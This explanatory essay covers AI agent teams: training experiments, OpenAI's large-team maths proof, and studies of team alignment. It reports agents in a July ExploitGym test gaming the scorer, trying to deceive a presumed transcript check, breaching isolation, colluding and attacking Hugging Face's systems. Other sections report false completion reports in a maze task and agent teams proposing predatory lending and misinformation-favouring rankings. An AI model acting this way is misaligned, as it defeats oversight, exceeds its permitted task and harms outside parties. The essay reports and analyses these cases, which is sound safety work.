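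Let *q* be the chance that one number gets from its owner to one particular teammate, which includes sending it, reading it and recording it correctly. An agent needs *N* − 1 such transfers. If they succeed independently, it receives everything with probability *q*ᴺ⁻¹. Any of the *N* agents could be the one that does, so

*P*(pooling) ≤ *N* · *q*ᴺ⁻¹.

In the search task, each agent explores a maze. Every junction has three doors leading onwards, and the next junction is ten moves away. After three junctions there are 27 end rooms, one of which is the exit. The team succeeds as soon as any agent reaches it. If *N* agents search independently, each with success rate *p*, the team succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as in best-of-*N*.

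| Agents | Pooling, upper limit for *q* = 0.7 | Independent search, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.997 |

Adding agents makes search easier, since only one has to succeed, but it makes pooling harder, since one missing number ruins the list. In a team of sixteen, each transfer would have to work about 99.3% of the time for one chosen agent to collect every number 90% of the time.

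### Why individually rewarded agents withheld their numbers

Jha and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the pooling task, using teams of four and 200 updates. The three trained versions below each learned from the same number of attempts.

| Training | Success in pooling |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Individual reward | 13% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% |
| Team reward | 93% |

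Imitation strengthens everything that successful teams did, including redundant messages, and makes no use of failed teams. Training with the team reward works better because it compares eight teams on the same problem and discourages what the weaker ones did.

At first, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end of training on the team reward, about 80% of teams followed the same protocol, in which each agent sends its number to everyone once. Part of the improvement came from agents sending their numbers sooner. Early in training, an agent typically wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning in its first turn, long enough for a teammate's message to interrupt it. Interrupted agents often turned to their inbox and never sent their own number. By the end, agents typically wrote 65 words in their first turn and sent their numbers before any message could arrive.

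Under individual reward, an agent is rewarded only if its own list is right. Sending its number uses tokens and does nothing directly to complete that list, so each agent is better off leaving the sending to others. But if every agent does this, none can complete the list. Jha and colleagues compare this social dilemma to a public goods game. Late in training, agents that never sent their number were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, but a silent agent's team succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. A team reward depends only on the team's success, so it discourages agents from staying silent.

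The agents don't appear to have withheld their numbers deliberately. Only 1% of the silent agents' turns mentioned reward or credit, and in 47% of turns they planned to send their number. Many had stopped to read an early message and never got round to sending it. Training on individual rewards gave them little incentive to change that habit. It may even have encouraged the habit slightly, because it compared each agent with the average of all 32 agents attempting the same problem. Those 32 included the agent's teammates, so helping a teammate raised the average that the helper had to beat.

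Self-interested agents can also fail to benefit from one another even when copying is clearly useful. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. An agent could spend tokens to see a peer's latest choice and its payoff. In groups running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, copied options were better in 93% of comparable cases than the best option the agent had found alone. But the groups soon concentrated on a few options and stopped exploring, and they earned about half as much reward per token as groups that couldn't watch one another. The information was useful, since a simple hand-written algorithm did gain from watching. The models' weights were fixed, so training might still teach them to use it.

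### How the teams divided the search

For the maze, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on demonstrations generated by a program. In these demonstrations, four scripted explorers announced which branch they were taking, preferred unclaimed branches, and reported the ones they had finished. A separate model, intended to work alone, was trained on the same mazes explored without messages. The table shows how often four agents found the exit before and after reinforcement learning.

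| Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best-of-four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward, with messages but no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Trained alone, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Every agent sees the doors at a junction in the same order, so agents with similar habits tend to try the same door first. Teams without messages succeeded much less often when the exit was behind the third door, while teams with messages did about equally well wherever it was. Agents that communicated also repeated one another's steps about half as much as those that didn't.

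Removing messages lowered performance by 19 points, but this overstates the value of communication because the silent teams started from a model that had learned from explorers who talked. Even before reinforcement learning, the silent teams were 12 points behind agents that had learned to search alone. Those agents made no agreement but spread almost evenly over the first three doors by chance.

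The comparison with best-of-four is fairer, because the solo learner saw the same problems, made the same number of attempts and had the same allowance per agent. The team led by 9.4 points, but it was already about 3 points ahead before reinforcement learning. The lead was not statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for two comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and remained significant after the correction. They trained each version only once, so a second run could give a different result.

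Without demonstrations, the team did no better than separate agents, so the paper's claim that organisation emerges from a shared reward holds for pooling but not for search. In search, a script supplied the method and training refined it. The agents kept using the script's two types of message throughout.

The agents also used their messages imperfectly. All four announced a branch before reading anyone else's announcement, and 40% of these first claims duplicated an earlier one, which is what random choice among three doors would produce. Only 14% of later claims were duplicates. Agents also sometimes falsely reported that a branch was finished when they had seen at most half of it. The branch contained the exit in 13% of these cases. Most of these false reports said that the agent had checked every door, as the scripted reports did. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the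 branch with the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

Individual reward did no harm in the maze. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. This gives agents a reason to read messages but not to send them, because only the agent that reached the exit was rewarded, and reporting a dead end helped its rivals. Claiming a branch, however, can benefit the sender by keeping others away. The dead-end reports may be left over from the demonstrations, since the rest of the training changed the agents' behaviour very little.

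### From four agents to sixteen

Jha and colleagues tested the trained models in larger teams without further training. The table shows by how many percentage points the team-reward version led.

| Agents | Pooling, lead over imitation | Search, lead over best-of-*N* |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in training | 58 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 80 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 18 | −1.6 |
| 16 | all versions largely failed | 0.0 |

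The pooling protocol therefore worked in teams larger than any the agents had trained in. The paper's headline figure, a success rate over 25 times that of the strongest baseline, comes from teams of eight. The ratio is so high partly because the baseline's success rate had fallen to about 2%, while the team-reward version still succeeded about 55% of the time.

An agent in a team of four may have heard from any combination of its three teammates, which gives 8 possibilities. In a team of sixteen there are 32,768, so an agent needs a general rule, such as waiting until it has heard from every teammate. If every agent sends once, the number of messages delivered rises from 12 to 240, and these messages take up space in each agent's history. Agents in teams of four already made copying errors. In 71% of their failures in the second half of training, an agent had received every number but submitted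 a list containing a wrong one.

In search, the lead disappeared because separate agents also approached perfect success. Communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed. Four agents that communicated did nearly as well as six that did not. But when tested alone, an agent trained in a team did 8.3 points worse than one trained alone.

All the added agents were copies of the trained model, so these tests don't show whether it could work with unfamiliar partners, a common difficulty in Overcooked.

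### A small reproduction

Later in November, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a tutorial on training the same 0.6-billion-parameter model to pool numbers in teams of four. According to Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), the tutorial's example takes about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50.

A Japanese summary, oaoage's *TRL* (2026), gives the results. Success rose from an average of 6.6% over the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% over the last five, and the tokens used per team fell by 37%. The final model solved 26 of 32 problems kept out of training. An untrained team given eight attempts at each problem reached only 37.5% and used about 13 times as many tokens as the trained team used for one attempt.

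This is useful evidence that the pooling result doesn't depend on one laboratory's set-up or a large budget. But the example repeats the result that was easier to establish, since no agent can solve the pooling task alone, and doesn't test the smaller lead over best-of-*N* in the maze. The tutorial's separate run, which used Hugging Face's own training software, reached 60.9% after 50 updates, so the exact score depends on the details and length of training.

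### Missing single-agent controls

Jha and colleagues say theirs is the first trained team of this kind to beat best-of-*N* from an agent trained alone on a matched budget. They contrast it with Zarov and colleagues' Avalon-M1, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. Their main objection is that Zarov and colleagues did not train a separate single-agent model on the same tasks.

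That objection is fair. A fifth of Avalon-M1's training attempts used a single agent, but they accounted for only about a tenth of its training tokens, so the model had much less practice working alone than in a team. Jha and colleagues add that a single agent recovers about three fifths of the team's gain when given as many tokens as the team. Zarov and colleagues put the share at about four fifths, which makes the objection stronger. They also found that selecting from eight independent attempts scored about as well as the team.

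The s³ experiment lacks a different control, in which a single agent gets the whole team's tokens. A complete search of the maze can take 780 moves, which is usually more than a single agent's tokens allow. With four times as many tokens, a single agent might find the exit as often as the team does, though more slowly.

### Whether dividing a search makes specialists

Jha and colleagues describe the agents' roles as emergent and complementary. The agents in the maze divided the labour, but they did the same kind of work in different places, much like the Kimi subagents that each analysed one video file. An agent that took the left branch in one maze was no better at left branches in the next, and any teammate could have taken its place. This is context-level specialisation in a weak sense, since only the agents' histories differed, whereas the cleaners and eaters in Cleanup had separate weights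 and did different jobs.

In pooling, training made the agents more alike. The Gini index of messages sent per agent, where 0 means that all agents send equally many, fell from 0.30 to 0.04. Every number mattered equally, and the most reliable way to share them was for all agents to do the same thing.

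## OpenAI's large agent teams: a mathematical proof and an unauthorised attack

Jha and colleagues' largest teams had sixteen small models. In 2026, OpenAI had groups of a thousand or more agents working together, running on some of its strongest models. One of these groups formed without permission in July, and about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. In September, OpenAI itself assembled a group of about 10,000 agents, which produced what the company presents as the solution to a famous mathematical problem.

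### What OpenAI has said about the training

Most of the public information comes from interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for earlier systems that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. His main disclosure, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another, and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

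Brown called this very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, much as early messages interrupted the smaller models in s³. Brown attributed the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and more capable. He had also complained in 2025 that research on agent teams guided the agents too closely. OpenAI's current agents choose their own structure for each task.

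OpenAI has not disclosed how it calculates the reward. "Encouraged to achieve objectives together" could mean one team reward, as in s³, or an individual reward with a bonus for helping. OpenAI also hasn't said how it assigns credit, how large the training teams are, or how much of a model's training happens in teams. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell which of the methods in earlier sections its training resembles.

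### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

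OpenAI's staff made the broadest decisions about how to divide the work:

1. They split the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others had to prove that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working on a set of easier problems, solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other Millennium Problems and gave them the new result.
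4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on.

The group that found the proof had received guidance of this last kind. The group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. While they worked, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the same model.

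The agents generated about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Even if the messages averaged a thousand words, they would make up only about 3% of the output, so the agents mostly worked on their own. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

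Much less is known about specialisation inside the group. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese summary of Brown's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, says that agents can divide up work among themselves, check one another's work and organise themselves in layers. OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of this. The agents ran on versions of one model, so any specialisation probably came from differences in their contexts.

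The proof has strong but incomplete support. OpenAI used its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation took another 17 hours. A Lean check rules out gaps in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement, while TechSpot noted that mathematicians outside the company had yet to review the paper.

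The origin of the method is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their approach. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the model.

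Brown said in the interview, published as *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), that he would attribute less than 10% of the credit to multi-agent work and the rest mainly to a very powerful model. His judgement is informed, but OpenAI did not run the experiment that would test it. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that running thousands of agents was too expensive for OpenAI to check this.

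His figure also depends on what "credit" means. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that a single agent could eventually have found the proof. If so, the team would deserve little credit for making the proof possible, but nearly all the credit for producing it within a week.

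### How isolated agents formed a team

The July incident began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which makes those tasks impossible.

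The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied over 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined in, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

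Nobody had assigned roles, but several soon developed:

| Role | Work | How agents came to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | started the message board | was stuck on an impossible task |
| Main coordinator | planned the research and sent hundreds of assignments | had the same task as the founder, which gave it its notes, and a much larger remaining budget |
| Recruiters | persuaded others to run risky experiments | received the job from the main coordinator |
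| Volunteers | ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt | often had little budget left |
| Attack coordinators | assigned agents to different parts of the attack | one had just made an important advance |

Pathways AI, a newsletter, says that leaders emerged almost purely because of the information they came across and shared. But resources mattered too. The founder handed over its research to the main coordinator, then a newcomer, partly because the newcomer could keep working for longer.

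The coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work, such as naming an owner for a file and letting others veto a change. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a backup looked up what the group had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left it in charge. The rules did not always work this well. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan, and some agents ignored requests to wait.

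These details need some caution because the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model, and almost all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

### A false belief and a shared aim

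The agents tried to pass the test without doing their tasks as intended. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct final answer for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine each transcript and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. Most of their later work aimed to deceive this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find legitimate solutions.

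As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer the group already had. The belief was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted, and it could not normally report back. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. More agents and better communication spread the mistaken belief instead of correcting it.

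By 13 July the group still had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judge that it reached several intermediate goals that a single agent probably couldn't have reached even if it had run for a very long time, though they did not run a single agent for comparison. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. A large fraction of the agents, including every important coordinator of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, for unknown reasons.

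Few agents seem to have objected. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. Many recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious in reasoning quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong. Others that stayed out may just have been busy with something else.

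This group reverses the usual relation between the three senses of a common goal. Each agent was scored on its own task, so the agents did not share a reward. Yet for several days most of them pursued the same goal, which nobody at OpenAI intended. Agents can therefore work as a team without a shared reward, and good teamwork is not evidence that the team has the right goal.

This unity was partly self-interested. A general way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, much as reports from teammates helped each agent search the maze in s³. But some agents ran experiments that could only benefit others. According to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, some urged others to accept "permadeath", even if it meant sacrificing their own goals.

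The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, and told some that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment eventually prepared to run it. But minutes before submitting its work, it decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group, and deleted the experiment.

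### What caused the cooperation

Brown says a misaligned model caused the incident, not the use of many agents. 许 summarises Brown's view as being that highly cooperative agents can work together on the right task or jointly optimise the wrong reward. That may be correct, but it doesn't rule out the training as a cause, because the training also shaped what the model tries to do.

At least four possible causes explain different parts of what happened. The impossible tasks and the agents' beliefs about scoring explain why so many looked for a way to cheat. They don't explain well why agents helped others to their own disadvantage, since the test gave no points for a teammate's success, and individual rewards had given the agents in s³ little reason for such help.

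One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases and that this could explain their willingness to help. The investigators weren't allowed to pursue the question, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from their report.

Training could also have encouraged the behaviour without anyone intending to train a team. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that copied answers from those boards earned higher scores, training would have reinforced looking for them.

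The agents' similarity probably made cooperation easier. Many messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents often understood them at once. At least two agents also seem to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox. Similarity may also explain why nearly all the agents made the same choice about the attack, but not why they chose to join it instead of refusing.

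The agents were able to do what they did because OpenAI's attempt to isolate them failed and because, for this test, it had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped many of the group's actions. Stronger isolation would have prevented the team from forming, but it would not have made the agents any less willing to join one.

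The evidence can therefore separate the opportunity and reason for cheating from the tendency to cooperate, but it can't show how much of that tendency came from team training, rewards for unauthorised cooperation, or the similarity between the models. The group contained far more copies of the research model than of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the published figures don't include how many of each OpenAI launched, so it's unclear which model was more likely to join.

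collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports the later discovery of about 18,000 posts on an old public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was apparently to look up information on the web within a time limit, and they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts believe this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. So such groups can form without hacking tasks, but these agents may well have had similar training and were probably also near-copies of one another.

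Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. If those agents had no comparable team training, such training can't be necessary for this kind of contact, though it might still explain the scale and persistence of the July group.

Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment. They could put versions of a model from before and after team training in separate sealed environments, each with a harmless message board, and vary whether the tasks were possible and whether the other agents were copies. Outsiders can't do this with the main model from July, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to answer several questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

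OpenAI has said little about what it changed in training. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company slowed several runs and readjusted many processes, which he described as very painful, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He did not say whether OpenAI now rewards cooperation differently.

OpenAI has continued to develop agent teams as products. At its developer conference on 29 September, it presented teams of agents that divide work and collaborate, as 林 reported in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (2026). It has been slower to connect agents that serve different people. In December, a member of its technical staff said that OpenAI wanted its personal assistants, called Dots, to be able to talk to one another but was not actively working on it, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026).

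### What a larger team buys

Anthropic published a more systematic comparison of teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report that accompanied the model's release. According to Understanding AI, increasing the team from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and further gains were much smaller. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, which suggests that the largest team's main advantage was speed.

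Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes such returns with a parameter that economists use for human research. In the usual form of the model, *N* agents make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one. If one agent needs time *T*₁, then

time for the team = *T*₁ / *N*^λ,

total agent-hours = *T*₁ · *N*^(1 − λ).

At λ = 1, ten agents are ten times as fast and no work is wasted. At λ = 0, adding agents achieves nothing. Ord estimates a λ of between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is close to economists' estimates for people. For a task that would take one agent 100 hours, the two ends of that range give:

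| Agents | Hours, λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours, λ = 0.5 | Hours, λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 316 | 20.0 | 200 |
| 30 | 18.3 | 548 | 9.2 | 277 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 398 |

The first nine additional agents save between 68 and 80 hours. The next ninety speed the team up by the same factor but save only another 16 to 22 hours. The task costs 4 to 10 times as much with 100 agents as with one.

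The model fits the pattern in Anthropic's results. By Ord's range, ten agents would need 3.2 to 5 times as long as 100 to make the same progress, so they would take roughly 6 to 10 hours to match what 100 agents did in two. This is only a consistency check, because the range is for a different company's AI model.

If the same range holds for the Navier–Stokes team, its 10,000 agents worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed one to six years. The team used 100 years of agent time because much of its work would have been duplicated or spent on coordination. A team of 1,000 would have needed about 12 to 18 days. Brown's suggestion that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well is therefore plausible if only the proof matters, but less so if the deadline was four days. These figures are only rough illustrations, because they extend Ord's estimate to another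 model and a very different task.

The formula also assumes that a smaller team will always reach the same result, given enough time. When a single agent gets stuck, as in one of Park and colleagues' games, no value of λ describes the advantage of a team that does not get stuck. λ measures only how quickly a team advances, so a high value would not have helped the July agents while they were working on a check that did not exist.

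The parameter λ may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of research progress need to consider how quickly technology improves people's ability to use more research effort in parallel. If team training teaches agents to avoid repeating one another's work, λ should rise. Measuring λ before and after such training, on the same tasks and with the same underlying model, would show how much of the gain comes from learning to work together.

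## Experiments on whether teams of aligned models stay aligned

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably already looking for a way to cheat before they found one another. But a team might also cause harm even if each member would behave well alone, and testing them individually might not reveal this. Here, a model counts as aligned if it follows its developer's published behaviour guidelines, which is a lower bar than being ethical by every standard.

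### A misleading campaign that nobody planned

Suppose a bank asks a team of agents to sell a savings account that pays 5% interest for three months and 1% after that.

| Agent | What it sees | What it does | What the bank scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | customer surveys | reports that savers care most about the interest rate | accuracy of the report |
| Copywriter | the report and the opening rate | writes "Earn 5% interest" | clicks |
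| Page designer | the advert and the full terms | puts the terms on a linked page | sign-ups |
| Media buyer | the advert and a list of audiences | shows it to people planning to save for years | cost per customer |
| Checker | each sentence and the product details | confirms that each sentence is true | false sentences caught |

A customer who deposits £10,000 for a year expects £500 in interest and gets about £200. Every sentence in the campaign is true, and no agent set out to mislead anyone.

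The argument that good members don't guarantee a good team assumes that each agent sees only its part, that each relies on the others to check the whole, and that the bank judges each on its own role. An agent that sees the advert, the terms and the audience has enough information to notice the problem. But it may still assume that the checker has dealt with it, and an agent scored on sign-ups has little reason to object. A duty to object would give it a reason, but the duty helps only if the agent sees enough to notice the problem and the others have to listen.

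William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on interactions between AI systems, mentions a similar result about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. He writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

These arguments show what can happen but not how often it does. A single agent could also have written the bank's campaign, so experiments should compare a team with the same model working alone.

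### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with individual agents on 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, set up the teams with prompts alone and did not train them.

Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. The team's members had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they exchanged emails until a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles, along with instructions to simulate the discussion. Models from several developers then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from the guidelines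 for Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from lending. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities that often refinanced or paid late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed loans that would help customers build a credit history. A team of agents running on the same model proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

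Across the ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams scored 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which get top marks for ethics and very low marks for business. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38, while the models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations in the human ratings and 1.74 in the models' ratings. Only one person rated each proposal, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

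The claim that teams were more effective needs more caution, because the business criteria rewarded aggressive timelines and penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. A high score therefore partly means that the team did what the client asked.

Scoring in the two software tasks did not depend on judges. In one, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles and attract as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. In the other, they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores reflected the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

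The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

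With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment, and the teams lost most of their business advantage. This suggests that much of the advantage came from doing things a single agent would not do. In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful both alone and in a team, so the gap stayed the same. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 specifically for safety when acting as an agent, but the experiment can't show which change in the model mattered.

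Results for other models varied too. Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had no general gap, because it also proposed unethical plans when working alone. Shen and colleagues rescored the GPT models' proposals against OpenAI's published guidelines and found differences in only some of the tasks. GPT-5-mini's results are weak evidence about ethics in teams, because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format. A conference abstract of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, but the "can be" in the later title fits these results better than "are".

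### What happened inside the teams

The teams' records showed both narrow views and reliance on others, the first two premises of the argument. Shen and colleagues didn't test the third premise, because they scored only each team's finished work and not its individual members. Agents that searched the web or projected finances did their jobs without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but other agents ignored them and later stopped including them. Some agents responded to a harmful idea by adding a caveat, so the final proposal contained both.

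One run of the news task shows how a team can contradict its own aims. The single agent's program ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

which pushes doubtful articles down the list. In the team, one agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation, while another ranked the articles by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

With a confidence of 0.9, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a ranking score of 0.90 and one with a misinformation score of 0.1 gets 0.34, so the false article comes first. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 88% were false, compared with 20% for the single agent's program. The team's recommended articles drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

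The team's formula would make sense in a tool that picks out articles for fact-checkers, so the agent may have misunderstood its role rather than decided to spread falsehoods. Such a mistake still harms readers, and it happened to raise the business score.

In another run, an agent devised a strategy that favoured misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking program to approve it. The reviewer had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not check whether a change fitted their own work.

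The evidence doesn't support blaming narrow roles alone. The communications director wrote the entire proposal, so at least one agent in every consulting team saw the complete plan. Shen and colleagues varied the hierarchy, contact lists and mix of roles in 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, and found that these had little effect. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered much more.

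A team differs from a single agent in several ways, including that its members have separate histories, exchange messages and face pressure to help colleagues. To isolate the effect of seeing only part of the task, researchers could give a single agent the team's subtasks one at a time, each with an empty history and no messages from colleagues.

### When every member sees the whole problem

Models can change their moral judgements in a group even when none of them has a narrow role. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, testing each model alone and in groups of two or three identical copies. Every copy saw the full dilemma. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree, and then each copy privately rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good.

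Groups were more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Their ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch that kills one person to save many.

The statistical model estimates a number β, and being in a group multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by e^β. For direct harm, β was 0.594, so the odds were about 1.8 times as high in a group. If a model working alone gave a rating above 4 in 30% of cases, a group member would do so in about 44%.

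All six models shifted in the same direction. Estimated separately for each model, the factor ranged from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 to 5.2 for Gemma 3. The shift in GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. Groups of people show a similar shift, but Keshmirian and colleagues find that the reasons differ. People in groups give more weight to consequences, while the models in groups became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people they know.

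This is weaker evidence of misalignment than the consulting results, because philosophers disagree about the right answer to such dilemmas. It shows that a group's judgement can't be predicted from its members' judgements alone. Some of the shift may come from thinking for longer, since a model working alone didn't have six rounds of discussion in which to reconsider.

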